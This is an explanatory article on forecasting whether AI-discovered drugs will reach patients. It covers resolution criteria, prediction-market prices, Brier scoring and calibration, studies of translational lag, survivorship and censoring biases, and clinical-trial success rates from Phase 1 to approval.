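# Forecasting whether AI-driven scientific discoveries reach patients and practice

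## What is forecast and how forecasts are scored

Translation is the passage of a research finding into something that people use in practice, such as an approved drug, a diagnostic test or a program that reads scans in a hospital. In medicine, artificial intelligence (AI) systems are now used early in this process to identify proteins that a drug might act on and to design molecules that act on them. Companies call a drug "AI-discovered" if its target or molecule was found or designed with substantial use of AI, though there is no agreement on how much use counts as substantial. Such a discovery must pass a long series of tests and decisions before it helps patients, so scientists, investors and health planners try to forecast which discoveries will get through, and when. A usable forecast gives a probability for a stated event, usually with a date, and forecasters can choose from many events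 between the laboratory and the clinic.

### From a laboratory result to routine use

Suppose a research group uses an AI system to find a protein that drives scarring in diseased kidneys, and a company designs a molecule to block it. The molecule works in a dish, and the company then tests it in animals to learn whether it is toxic and at what dose. In the United States, the company sends the animal data and its plan for the first human trial to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides which drugs companies may sell. According to *Step 3*, a page of the FDA's guide to drug development, reviewers have 30 days to look at this application and can stop the trial with a "clinical hold", though they rarely do.

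Human trials come in three main phases. In Phase 1, the company gives the drug to between 20 and 100 people, often healthy volunteers, to find out how much the body tolerates and what the immediate side effects are. Phase 2 enrolls up to several hundred patients with the disease. It provides more safety data and the first signs of efficacy, but the FDA notes that such trials are too small to show whether the drug will benefit patients. Phase 3 trials are meant to show this, and they enroll 300 to 3,000 patients and last one to four years. Before the trial starts, the company chooses a primary endpoint, the main outcome on which the trial will be judged. For the kidney drug, this might be how much filtering capacity patients lose over two years compared with a control group.

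If the results are good, the company applies for approval. The FDA's *Step 4* explains that the agency can refuse to file an incomplete application. Once it accepts an application, its reviewers go through all the data and its inspectors visit trial sites to look for fabricated or withheld results. The agency may then approve the drug or ask for further studies, in which case the company can drop the drug. Even after approval, patients get the drug only if doctors prescribe it and somebody pays for it.

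So "the kidney drug will succeed" could mean that it enters Phase 1, that it meets its primary endpoint in Phase 3, that the FDA approves it by the end of 2034, or that most eligible patients are taking it by 2040. These have very different probabilities, since each later event usually requires the earlier ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that the drug had to clear four hurdles, the last being approval, and had a 70% chance at each if it cleared the ones before. Its chance of approval would be 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%. Someone who took 70% for the chance of approval would overestimate it by a factor of almost three. Specialists use "likelihood of approval" to mean the share of drugs entering a given phase that regulators eventually approve, so the figure means little without the phase.

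The requirements for approval can change. The FDA's guide still lists data from two large controlled trials as what companies should have before they apply. In February 2026 the agency's leaders announced a new default of one adequate trial plus confirmatory evidence, which US law has allowed since 1997. The FDA followed in June with a revised draft guidance, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products*, and public comments on it closed in September. That same month the leaders of the European Medicines Agency argued against making a single trial a "rigid, default position", according to *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*, a December 2026 column in the trade publication Clinical Supply Leader. The FDA's break with past practice may be smaller than it sounds. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026)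 found that from 2017 onwards the most common number of studies behind a new approval was already one. Still, a forecaster who relies on approvals from the 2000s is using decisions made under a different standard, and US and European approvals are separate events to forecast.

### Resolution criteria

Resolution criteria are the rules that decide whether a forecast event counts as having happened. Metaculus, a website where members of the public make scored forecasts, compares resolution criteria to a legal contract. If two people read the same question differently, they are forecasting different things, and one of them will get a bad score because the question was ambiguous. The question "Will the kidney drug be approved by 2034?" leaves open which regulator must approve it, for which disease, and whether "by 2034" includes that year. If the question is whether the first *AI-discovered*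 drug will win approval, its writer must also say who decides what counts as AI-discovered.

Some questions are never scored, even when they are carefully drafted. Metaculus resolves a question as "ambiguous" when the facts remain unclear, and annuls it when events overturn an assumption behind it. For example, it might annul a question about a Phase 3 result if the company ran out of money before the trial began and the criteria didn't cover that possibility.

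Small differences in the wording of a forecast question are easy to miss when only the probability is quoted. In June 2026, after a hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship, Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* reported prices from two prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. Prices on one market implied a 5% chance that the World Health Organization would declare a hantavirus *pandemic* that year. Prices on the other implied a 7% chance that it would declare a *public-health emergency of international concern*, which is a different declaration.

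### Where the probabilities come from

Most careful forecasts start from a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred among comparable past cases. Those past cases are called the reference class, and choosing them requires judgement. For the kidney drug, the reference class could be all drugs that entered Phase 2, only kidney drugs, or only AI-discovered ones. A narrower class resembles the drug more closely but contains fewer cases, sometimes too few to give a reliable rate. The forecaster then adjusts the base rate up or down using what is known about this particular drug. Markets, forecasting platforms and expert surveys combine many such judgements into one number.

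In a prediction market, the usual contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. Someone who thinks the kidney drug has a 40% chance of approval would buy that contract at 30 cents and sell it at 50. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down, and observers read the price at which trade settles as a probability. *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2006) examines this reading in a simple model. It makes a standard assumption about attitudes to risk (logarithmic utility, under which each extra dollar matters less the richer a person is). A trader with wealth *y* who believes the chance is *q* and faces a price *p* then buys *y*(*q* − *p*) / [*p*(1 − *p*)] contracts, where a negative number means selling. If traders' wealth is unrelated to their beliefs, purchases and sales balance only when the price equals the average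 belief. Otherwise, the price is an average of beliefs weighted by wealth.

This work responds to an objection that the economist Charles Manski raised in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (2004). Suppose traders are indifferent to risk and stake all their money whenever the price differs from their belief. At a price of 33 cents, a buyer risks 33 cents per contract and a seller risks 67, so the same money buys twice as many contracts as it can sell. The market then needs two sellers for every buyer, and the price shows only that a third of the traders put the chance above 33%, not what traders believe on average. Few people bet like that. Under more ordinary assumptions, Wolfers and Zitzewitz found that the price stays very close to the average belief between about 20 and 80 cents, and that the gap is widest near $0 and $1. A price of 4 cents is therefore a rougher guide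 to the average belief than a price of 45 cents. Even when the price matches the average belief, that belief may be wrong.

On a forecasting platform such as Metaculus, users submit probabilities instead of trading, and can revise them as news arrives. Metaculus publishes the median of these forecasts, giving more weight to recent ones. Outliers affect a median less than a mean. If five people answer 5%, 10%, 12%, 20% and 60%, the median is 12% and the mean is 21.4%. Users compete for scores, and in some tournaments for prizes, but they do not stake money against each other.

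For an expert survey, researchers pick people who know the field, ask each for a probability and report the mean or median. A survey can reach specialists who would never open a trading account, but it records their views at only one point in time, and they often face no consequence for being wrong. The wording of the question also matters, because the share of people who expect an event is not its probability. Wolfers and Zitzewitz report that on the eve of the 2004 US presidential election, polls showed that about 62% of the public expected George W. Bush to win, while the market contract on his victory cost 55 cents. These figures are compatible, because if every expert in a survey gave the kidney drug a 55% chance, 100% of them would expect it to succeed.

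The methods can give similar probabilities. In the June article, Scientific American reported a 34% chance on one market and 32% on another that 2026 would be the hottest year on record, compared with 28% in climate scientist Zeke Hausfather's projections. Judging which source deserves more trust requires scoring their forecasts against outcomes.

### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure is the Brier score. Take the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, square it, and average over all the forecasts. Lower is better. Suppose three people forecast the kidney drug's approval, at 2%, 30% and 50%:

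| Forecast | Score if the drug is not approved | Score if it is approved |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.0004 | 0.9604 |
| 30% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Always saying 50% gives 0.25 whatever happens, which makes that number a handy mark for a forecaster who knows nothing.

The error is squared so that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. A more obvious rule would give forecasters the probability they had put on whatever happened, with higher scores better. The Metaculus *Scores FAQ* explains that this rule is not "proper", meaning that honesty is not the best strategy under it. Someone who believes an event has an 80% chance and reports 80% can expect a score of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, but can expect 0.80 by reporting 100%. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the squared-error score for weather forecasts to encourage honest reporting. In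 *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), he complained that existing systems tempted forecasters into "hedging".

Brier also showed how to compare a forecaster's score with the base rate. In his example, a forecaster gave probabilities of rain on ten occasions, and it rained on three. Forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.21, while the forecaster scored 0.095. (Brier reported 0.42 and 0.19 because his scale runs from 0 to 2.) The difference reflects what the forecaster knew beyond the base rate. Without this comparison, a Brier score is hard to interpret. If events happen 2% of the time, always forecasting 2% scores about 0.02, which looks excellent but requires no insight into any single case. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 essay from Astral Codex Ten, likewise says that the share of questions a forecaster gets "right" depends entirely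 on how hard the questions were. Comparing forecasters fairly therefore requires giving them all the same questions.

Calibration and the AUC (short for "area under the curve") separately measure two things that the Brier score combines. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so about 30% of the drugs to which a forecaster gives a 30% chance should succeed. A forecaster who gives every drug the base rate is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell a good drug from a bad one. The AUC measures that second ability. It is the chance that a model ranks a random success above a random failure, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If a model gives 60% and 30% to two drugs that later succeed, and 40%, 20% and 10% to three that fail, it ranks five of the six possible pairs of a success and a failure correctly, for an AUC of 0.83. Halving all five probabilities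 would not change the AUC, because it depends only on their order, so a model with a high AUC can still be poorly calibrated.

### Why track records build slowly

If the FDA rejects the drug in the earlier example, the 2% forecast scores much better than the 30% forecast. But if the true chance of approval was 20%, the 30% forecast was better because it was closer. Aldous (2021), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, shows that when the true chance is *p* and the forecast is *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The first term comes from chance, which no forecaster can remove, and the second comes from the forecaster's own error. With *p* at 20%, the expected score is 0.17 for the 30% forecast and 0.19 for the 2% forecast, where lower is better. On a single drug, however, there is an 80% chance that the FDA rejects it and the 2% forecast scores better.

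More questions make the better forecaster more likely to lead, but the advantage grows slowly. If the same two people gave the same two answers on ten unrelated drugs, each with a true chance of 20%, the better forecaster would lead about 62% of the time. After a hundred drugs, that would rise to about 81%. In Aldous's simulations, a forecaster whose typical error was 10 percentage points beat one with an error of 15 points in only about three-quarters of 100-question contests. With 300 contestants, some of them almost perfect, the most likely winner was around the hundredth most accurate, because a crowd of slightly worse forecasters contains a few very lucky ones. Aldous warns that the model treats everyone's errors as independent, which won't be true of real forecasters who read the same news. A Metaculus employee reached a similar result in *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*,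 where a forecaster who was off by 6.5 points on average beat a perfect one in about 24% of 50-question tournaments. Drug forecasts are less informative than these simulations assume, because ten drugs aimed at the same protein may succeed or fail together and so provide less evidence than ten unrelated drugs.

Building a track record on long-range questions takes years. Someone who starts in 2027 and makes ten forecasts a year, each about approval within eight years, will see the first scores in 2035 and the hundredth in 2044, unless events settle some questions early. A track record is useful because accuracy tends to persist. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, a study of a geopolitical tournament, found that people who had been highly accurate tended to remain so. But hardly anyone has a track record on long-range questions. In a medical example from Astral Codex Ten, two AI forecasting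 systems put the chance that the US rate of respiratory infections such as colds would halve by 2040 at 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster (a person with a proven record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments) said 5 to 10%. Their agreement is only somewhat reassuring, because all three may share the same mistake. The forecasts can't be scored until about 2040, and possibly not even then, since one of the systems pointed out that the country has no routine count of colds.

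Forecasters can shorten the wait by choosing nearer events, such as the next Phase 2 result, but skill at predicting these may not carry over to approval or use. Researchers can also test AI systems on events that are already over. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) explains why this can inflate scores. Information from after the supposed forecast date leaks into the test in many ways, for instance through a search result that someone updated later, so a system can appear to have predicted an answer that it had in effect already seen.

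## How long discoveries take to reach patients

A forecaster estimating when the kidney drug in the earlier example will reach patients needs to know how long comparable discoveries have taken. The translational lag is the time between a stated starting point in research and a stated point of use. The most commonly quoted figure, 17 years, comes from a rough calculation of how fast doctors adopt procedures that trials have already supported, so it is a poor guide to how long a new molecule takes to become a drug. Studies that measure the lag for approved drugs from research on their targets have found medians of 22 and 36 years, which differ mostly because the researchers chose different starting points.

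### Where the 17 years come from

*Managing Clinical Knowledge for Health Care Improvement* (Balas and Boren, 2000) examined nine procedures that each had a landmark trial, including flu vaccination, mammography and beta blockers after a heart attack. For each procedure, it divided the latest rate of use by the number of years since the trial. Mammography had reached 70.4% about 15 years after a 1982 trial, or 4.7 percentage points a year. The average across all nine was 3.2 points a year. At that rate, use takes 50 / 3.2 = 15.6 years to rise from zero to 50%, and the steps before a trial is published bring the total to about 17 years.

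The estimate depends heavily on the 50% threshold. At the same rate of uptake, use would reach 25% about 8 years after publication and 80% after 25 years. Balas and Boren asked whether half was good enough to count as success. They also assumed that nobody used the procedure before the landmark trial and that use then rose at a constant rate.

Averaging the speeds of the nine procedures hides how much they differed. Going by the dates in the paper's references, cholesterol screening was on course to reach 50% use in about 8 years, and clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks in 45. Averaging the nine times directly gives about 20 years. The 15.6-year figure is lower because averaging speeds gives the fast procedures more weight.

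A year later the National Academies' *Crossing the Quality Chasm* (2001), a report on the quality of American health care, cited the calculation for a lag of "about 15 to 20 years" between the discovery of better treatments and their routine use. Balas and Boren had started counting from a trial in patients, by which point most drugs already have years of research behind them, but a reader could easily take "discovery" to mean the earlier laboratory finding.

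The estimate has held up fairly well for what it measures. Khan and colleagues followed five cancer control practices from publication to implementation. *So what?*, a 2025 article on how proven practices spread, reports that these took an average of 15 years, with 13 for doctors' advice to quit smoking and 21 for mammography. But by Balas and Boren's method, mammography took only about 11 years to reach 50% use, so two reasonable ways of timing the same procedure can differ by a decade.

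### Studies with different starting and end points

Other researchers had also arrived at 17 years, but they were measuring something else. Grant, Green and Mason (2003) took five advances in the care of newborn babies and traced the research behind them through four generations of citations. The citations spanned 13 years for artificial surfactant, which keeps premature babies' lungs open, 21 years for intravenous feeding, and 17 for the other three. Wratschko (2009) gave a range of 10 to 17 years from a drug's discovery to its sale.

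A 2011 review collected these and other estimates from 23 papers and found that few were comparable. The table shows some of the estimated lags.

| What the researchers timed | Clock starts | Clock stops | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs developed in the US in the 1980s and 1990s | First human testing | Marketing approval | 7.5 |
| Research cited in UK clinical guidelines | Publication | Guideline | 8 (range 0 to 49) |
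| FDA-approved drugs | Synthesis of the molecule | FDA approval | 11.5 |
| Treatments for heart attacks | Publication of a trial | Expert recommendation | 6 to 13 |
| Case histories of drugs, 1970–1995 | Enabling research | Arrival on the market | 28 (range 11 to 67) |
| The electrocardiogram | Earliest relevant publication | Clinical advance | 306 |

The reviewers doubted that any single number could describe these delays. Most studies timed well-documented stages, such as the wait between a trial and its publication. Very few covered the route from basic research to a first test in people, and only Balas and Boren followed a finding into practice. Some totals added the average for one stage in one field of medicine to the average for another stage in a different field. The reviewers also suggested that 17 years kept recurring because citation indexes and people's memories cover a limited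 period, which limits the lags that anyone can measure.

One of the reviewers' corrections looks mistaken, though. Balas and Boren allowed 6.3 years for evidence to get into reviews and textbooks, and one of the studies behind that figure gave a range of 6 to 13 years, so the reviewers concluded that the total should be 17 to 23 years. But Balas and Boren calculated the final stretch, from textbooks to practice, by subtracting 6.3 from 15.6. If evidence takes longer to reach textbooks, the final stretch shrinks by the same amount and the total stays at 17.

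An average lag also hides cases where doctors adopted a treatment without evidence. Experts took up to 13 years after the trials to recommend clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks, and a shorter lag would have been good for patients. Meanwhile, doctors spent 25 years giving many similar patients lidocaine to prevent irregular heartbeats, without evidence that it helped, and adopting it sooner would have been bad for them.

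### From a first description to a famous study

In *Life Cycle of Translational Research for Medical Interventions*, Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues (2008) tried to measure the lag from first description to first highly cited article in the same way for many treatments. They chose treatments that at least one article with 1,000 or more citations had claimed to be effective between 1990 and 2004. They dated the first description from the earliest publication on preparing, isolating or synthesizing the substance, or from the first patent if that came earlier. According to the results quoted on the medical blog Science-Based Medicine, the median lag was 24 years, and the middle half of the lags ran from 14 to 44 years. Counting from the first description of any drug in the same class raised the median to 27 years.

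The 24-year lag runs to the publication of a famous article, not to approval or routine use, and the set includes treatments that did not live up to the article. The median lag was 44 years for claims that later studies contradicted or found to be exaggerated, and 17 years for claims that still stood. This 17 measures something different from the earlier 17-year figures. Vitamin E and estrogens, for example, had been available for decades before studies in the 1990s reported implausibly large effects on survival. Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues took such long lags as a reason to distrust claims of large new benefits from old substances. The lags don't show that good treatments were delayed. For forecasting how long an effective treatment will take, 17 years is the better figure from this study, though even among treatments whose claims still stood, the lags ranged from 4 to 50 years.

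### Dating approved drugs from their targets

Approval is a clear end point for timing a drug's development, but the starting point is harder to choose. In 2014, scientists at the drug company Novartis published a chronology of all 113 first-in-class drugs (the first to act on a particular target or biological pathway) that the FDA approved from 1999 to 2013. They measured from the publication that made a dedicated search for the drug possible, usually the one that identified the target or the chemical family. The median time from that publication to approval was 22 years.

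The lag for the leukemia drug imatinib depends heavily on which discovery is taken as the start. In 1960 researchers found an abnormal chromosome in the white blood cells of patients with chronic myelogenous leukemia. In 1973 Janet Rowley showed that it arises when two chromosomes swap pieces, and in 1985 researchers found that the swap produces a fused protein, BCR–ABL, whose activity seemed to drive the cancer. The FDA approved imatinib, which blocks that protein, in 2001. That was 41 years after the abnormal chromosome was found, 28 after its origin was explained, and 16 after the target was identified. The Novartis group used 1985, which is sensible for measuring how long drug development takes once a target is known. Someone measuring how long basic biology takes to benefit patients would use 1960.

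McNamee, Walsh and Ledley (2017), in *Timelines of translational science*, wanted a starting point that didn't depend on anyone's judgement of which paper was the important one. They took the 138 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2010 to 2014 and counted the articles on each drug's target in PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers. Publications on a new subject tend to grow slowly, then exponentially, then slowly again. The team fitted the curve

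log *N* = log *L* / (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *t*₀)))

where *N* is the total number of articles up to time *t*, *L* is the ceiling that the total approaches, *r* sets the pace and *t*₀ is the midpoint of the growth. Growth speeds up most sharply at *t*₀ − 1.32/*r*, which the team called the initiation of the technology. It slows down most sharply at *t*₀ + 1.32/*r*, and from then on the team treated the technology as established.

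The curve fitted the targets of 102 drugs, with a median initiation year of 1974. The median time from initiation was 25 years to the point where the target was established, 28 or 29 years to the first human trial (the paper gives both figures), and 36 years to approval. Human trials and regulatory review took a median of 8 of those years. In a companion paper, *Modeling timelines for translational science in cancer; the impact of technological maturation*, McNamee and Ledley found that cancer drugs approved between 1990 and 2006 reached approval an average of 41 years after initiation and 9 years after the established point.

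The 14-year difference between the Novartis study's estimate and this one largely reflects different starting points. For drugs in both studies, McNamee and colleagues found that their starting points were an average of 12 years earlier than the Novartis group's. For the cystic fibrosis drug ivacaftor, the curve puts initiation at 1976, when geneticists were beginning to search for the gene responsible for the disease. They identified it in 1989, and the FDA approved ivacaftor in 2012. The lag is therefore 36 years from the initiation date and 23 years from the gene's identification.

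The lag could also be measured from when the evidence linking a target to a disease is strongest, but it would then be negative for many older drugs. *Temporal trends in evidence supporting novel drug target discovery* (2025), a study of 433 targets, found that most kinds of evidence used to peak after the first approval and have tended to peak before it only since about 2015.

*The clinical trials puzzle* (Vasan, Morselli Gysi and Barabási, 2023) used records of more than 100,000 drug trials to divide the time into two stages. An average of 16 years passed between a protein's discovery and the first trial of a drug that acts on it, and another 6 years passed before the first approval. Both stages varied widely in the paper's examples. The protein DNMT1 was discovered in 1988, and a drug aimed at it entered trials 7 years later and was approved 9 years after that. TPH1 was discovered in 1987,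 and the first trial came 17 years later, followed by approval after another 3. The two averages add up to 22 years, the same as the Novartis median. That match deserves the same suspicion as the recurring 17, because Vasan and colleagues counted from the protein's discovery, whether or not anyone yet saw it as a drug target.

The 22 years from target to approval and the 17 years from evidence to practice overlap, so adding them to get a 39-year wait would count some years twice. Balas and Boren count from a trial, and trials come before approval. Most of their nine procedures were also vaccinations, screening tests and checkups, which spread differently from a new drug promoted by a company's sales force. Austin (2021), in *Opportunities and challenges in translational science*, put the time for a laboratory idea to reach all the patients who could benefit at "over 20 years". Given the lags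 above, that figure is best read as a minimum.

### A slow passage and a fast one

In 1971 the surgeon Judah Folkman proposed treating cancer by stopping tumors from growing the blood vessels that feed them. Researchers had suspected for decades that these vessels mattered, but according to Science-Based Medicine, this was the first explicit proposal to attack them. Researchers did not yet have a target for such a drug. In 1983 biochemists purified VEGF, a protein that makes blood vessels grow, and in 1989 other researchers cloned its gene. The FDA approved bevacizumab, an antibody that blocks VEGF, in 2004, 33 years after Folkman's proposal.

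CRISPR gene editing took a third of that time. In 2012 a team led by Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier showed that a short piece of RNA could direct a bacterial enzyme, Cas9, to cut DNA at a chosen place. In November 2023 the British regulator approved Casgevy, a CRISPR treatment for the inherited blood disorders sickle cell disease and beta thalassemia. The FDA approved it for sickle cell disease in December. Doctors collect blood stem cells from the patient, and technicians use CRISPR to disable a stretch of DNA that keeps a gene called BCL11A active in developing red blood cells. BCL11A shuts down fetal hemoglobin, the form of the oxygen-carrying protein that babies have before birth. With the gene turned down, the edited cells make fetal hemoglobin again, which compensates for the patient's faulty adult form.

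The 33 years for bevacizumab and the 11 for Casgevy are counted from different kinds of event. Folkman had an idea but no molecule, while the CRISPR developers had a tool they could apply to a disease that other people had spent decades working out. Doctors had noticed in the 1940s that newborns with sickle cell disease stay well while they still have fetal hemoglobin, and geneticists had identified BCL11A's role in 2008. If we count from when researchers had the gene each treatment depends on, bevacizumab took 15 years (1989 to 2004) and so did Casgevy (2008 to 2023). Counting bevacizumab from the purified protein instead gives 21 years, which still removes most of the 22-year difference.

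Casgevy moved quickly through human testing. The first patient received it in 2019, and trials and review took under five years, compared with the median of eight that McNamee and colleagues found. COVID-19 vaccines were faster still. Casgevy had the advantage of treating a severe disease, sickle cell, with a single treatment whose effect was large enough to show in a small trial. Of 31 sickle cell patients with long enough follow-up, 29 went at least a year without a severe pain crisis. The kidney drug would not have these advantages. Its trial has to detect a slower loss of kidney function over two years, which takes many more patients. Even after approval, Casgevy was still some way from routine use, because each patient needs chemotherapy to clear the bone marrow before the edited cells go back in, and only specialized hospitals can provide that.

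### Lags measured only on successes

Nearly all these studies start with a success and look backwards, so their average lags leave out discoveries that never reached patients. CRISPR is included in a discussion of lags because it has produced a medicine. McNamee and colleagues mention ribozymes, RNA molecules that can cut other RNA, as a technology that never did.

Suppose 100 discoveries look equally promising, and ten of them lead to approved drugs, after 8, 10, 11, 13, 14, 16, 19, 22, 26 and 31 years. A study of the approved drugs would correctly report a median lag of 15 years. But a similar new discovery would have a 5% chance of becoming a drug within 15 years, not 50%, because only five of the 100 did. The chance of success by a given date is the chance of ever succeeding multiplied by the share of successes that arrive by then, here 10% × 50%. A study of lags measures only the second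 number, and most promising discoveries never reach practice.

Selection can also distort comparisons among successful drugs. McNamee and colleagues found that drugs spent an average of 8.5 years in trials and review if testing began after the target was established, and 11.5 years if it began earlier. They found no drug that won approval before its target was established. Because the study includes only approved drugs, these findings don't show that companies should wait for the biology to mature. If companies working on immature targets tended to give up when trials dragged on, the slowest cases are missing and the true gap is larger than three years. If their drugs tended to fail early and cheaply, starting early might still be reasonable. The team acknowledged that it would need a comparison group of failed drugs to measure how much maturity affects success.

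### Discoveries that are still waiting

Recent discoveries cause a different problem because any lags that have already finished are necessarily short. For the rest, researchers know only how long the lag has lasted so far, which statisticians call censoring.

Imagine ten discoveries from 1996 and ten from 2016, observed in 2026. This is what has happened to them:

| | Reached patients within 10 years | Took 10 to 20 years | Still waiting in 2026 |
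|---|---|---|---|
| Ten discoveries from 1996 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Ten discoveries from 2016 | 3 | not yet known | 7 |

In both the older and newer groups, three out of ten discoveries reached patients within ten years, so the median lag is more than a decade and the newer discoveries were no faster. Counting only the completed lags gives a different result. Six of those ten lags are under ten years, so the median appears to be less than a decade, and the newer discoveries appear faster because all their completed lags are short. Early averages for AI-discovered drugs are open to the same error, because the field is young and the first drugs to finish will be the quick ones.

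The standard remedy is the Kaplan–Meier method, which includes each unfinished case for as long as it has been observed. All 20 discoveries count for the first ten years, after which 14 of them, or 70%, are still waiting. Only the 1996 group has been observed for the next ten. Seven of those discoveries were still waiting after ten years, and three of the seven were still waiting after 20. The estimated share still waiting after 20 years is therefore 0.70 × 3/7 = 30%. The share falls below half between 10 and 20 years, so the median wait is in that range, well above what the completed cases suggested.

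This method works only if the 2016 discoveries go on to behave as the 1996 ones did, and someone who expects AI to speed up research would dispute that. If the researcher treats an abandoned project as one they merely lost track of, the estimate will be too optimistic, because the method assumes the project still had the same chance of reaching patients as the others.

Vasan and colleagues used Kaplan–Meier curves to estimate the time until a protein's first trial and first approval. Even so, their average of 16 years before a first trial probably describes only the proteins that were eventually chosen for one. By their count, trials had tested only 12% of all human proteins, so 16 years can't be the typical wait for a newly discovered protein.

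Choosing drugs by their approval date similarly excludes long lags. The Novartis group found a median of 20 years for drugs that began with a known target, and 25 for drugs that researchers found by their effects on cells, animals or patients. Working from a target may have shortened development, as the group suggested, but some of the five-year difference may exist only because the slowest target-based drugs had not yet been approved. The main tools for working from targets only became available between about 1985 and 2000. A project that began with those tools in 1990 and took 30 years would have reached approval in 2020, seven years after the study's last approvals. Slow projects using the older approach had decades to succeed, and 29 of the 33 drugs found that way began before 1985.

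## How many promising discoveries reach practice

The earlier example, in which ten of 100 promising discoveries became drugs, used an invented success rate. The best-known study of real discoveries, *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ntzani and Ioannidis, 2003), found a rate half as high. It followed 101 laboratory findings whose authors had presented them as future treatments or preventives. About 20 years later, five were in licensed use. Drugs that have already reached human trials do only slightly better. In the large datasets, their likelihood of approval from Phase 1 is between 7% and 14%.

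### What became of 101 promising claims

The researchers searched six leading journals, including Science, Nature and Cell, for articles from 1979 to 1983 that clearly stated that the technology they described had new therapeutic or preventive promise. Because they chose findings by what the authors wrote at the time, the study includes the failures that the lag studies leave out. They followed each finding until October 2002, looking for licensed use and for randomized trials, in which chance decides which patients get the treatment.

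| Stage reached by October 2002 | Findings | Share of all 101 | Share of the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one published randomized trial | 27 | 27% | 27% |
| At least one trial with a favorable result | 19 | 19% | 70% |
| Licensed use | 5 | 5% | 26% |
| Extensive use for the licensed purpose | 1 | 1% | 20% |

Most of the losses came before any randomized trial. Seventy-four findings never had a published trial, while only eight had trials but no favorable result. So a forecaster who asks only whether a treatment would work if tested overlooks the stage at which most of these findings were lost. A favorable trial did not guarantee that a finding would reach practice, partly because one good result among several trials was enough to count as favorable.

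In the 2003 study, a finding that had not led to a published human study within 10 to 12 years was unlikely to lead to one later. McNamee and colleagues found a median of 28 or 29 years between a technology's initiation and the first human trial, but they counted from when the literature on a target begins to grow, often before anyone has a treatment in mind. The 2003 study counted from when scientists had already named a medical use, so the 10-to-12-year rule suits findings that somebody could already turn into a treatment and test. Anyone who had applied the rule to Folkman's 1971 proposal to attack tumors' blood vessels would have given up by 1983, six years before researchers cloned the gene for VEGF.

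The strongest predictor of human testing was having an industry author on the original article. Findings with an industry author reached human testing about eight times as fast (95% confidence interval 3 to 19). *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* (Ioannidis, 2006) reports a tenfold effect for industry authors and a threefold effect for industry support. The tenfold figure is well inside the interval of 3 to 19, so the two estimates are broadly consistent.

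An eightfold higher rate of entering trials makes a finding less than eight times as likely to have entered them after several years. If findings without industry authors entered trials at 1% a year, about 10% would have done so after ten years, compared with 57% at a rate of 8% a year. It is also unclear how much of the difference in speed the companies caused. Their money, chemists and toxicologists may help, but they also assign their scientists to findings that already look like products. The association is only with human testing, since five cases of licensing are too few to analyze.

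The base rate is also imprecise because it rests on five successes out of 101, which gives a 95% interval of about 2% to 11%. It counts only the discoveries that had been licensed after roughly two decades, and some of the other 96 may have succeeded since. *Predicting harms and benefits in translational trials*, a paper on the ethics of early trials, cites a study in which about 5% of high-impact basic science reports were translated "within 10 years". If that is the 2003 study, the paper has halved the follow-up time.

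The stroke treatments that reach human trials do not seem to be the best candidates. Ioannidis describes an analysis of 1,026 agents tested in animals with acute stroke. The agents that went on to human trials had reduced the area of dead brain tissue by about as much as the others.

### From Phase 1 to approval

Once a drug is in human trials, forecasters can draw on thousands of past cases. The most widely used data come from *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020* (2021), published by the American trade association BIO and two partners. It covers 12,728 decisions to advance or stop a project, defined as one drug for one disease. For each phase, BIO divided the number of projects that advanced by the number that either advanced or stopped, leaving out those still in progress. The table compares these rates with those in BIO's previous edition and with later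 rates from *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (2024), published by Norstella, a pharmaceutical data company.

| | BIO, 2006–2015 | BIO, 2011–2020 | Norstella, 2014–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 to Phase 2 | 63.2% | 52.0% | 47% |
| Phase 2 to Phase 3 | 30.7% | 28.9% | 28% |
| Phase 3 to application | 58.1% | 57.8% | 55% |
| Application to approval | 85.3% | 90.6% | 92% |
| Likelihood of approval from Phase 1 | 9.6% | 7.9% | 6.7% |

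The bottom row is the product of the four rows above it. For 2011–2020, that is 0.520 × 0.289 × 0.578 × 0.906 = 0.079. Of 1,000 projects that enter Phase 1, 520 reach Phase 2, 150 reach Phase 3, 87 reach a regulator and 79 win approval.

At the same rates, the likelihood of approval is 15% for a project entering Phase 2, 52% for one entering Phase 3 and 91% for one under review. With no other information, the kidney drug would have about a one-in-seven chance of approval at the start of its first trial in patients. If it got through that trial, its chance would more than triple. Phase 2 has the lowest pass rate because it is usually the first real test of whether the drug has any effect on the disease.

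Almost all of the decline from 9.6% to 6.7% comes from Phase 1. Replacing only the oldest Phase 1 rate with the newest would lower the overall figure from 9.6% to 7.1%. Drugs may not have become worse, since companies also stop projects for commercial reasons, and a company that abandons weak drugs sooner will have a lower Phase 1 rate. But if earlier abandonment were the explanation, I would expect better results in Phases 2 and 3, and those rates have slipped a little too. A separate analysis, *Dynamic clinical trial success rates for drugs in the 21st century* (2025), found that success rates had fallen since the early 2000s, then levelled off and recently begun to rise, so I would not extrapolate the decline.

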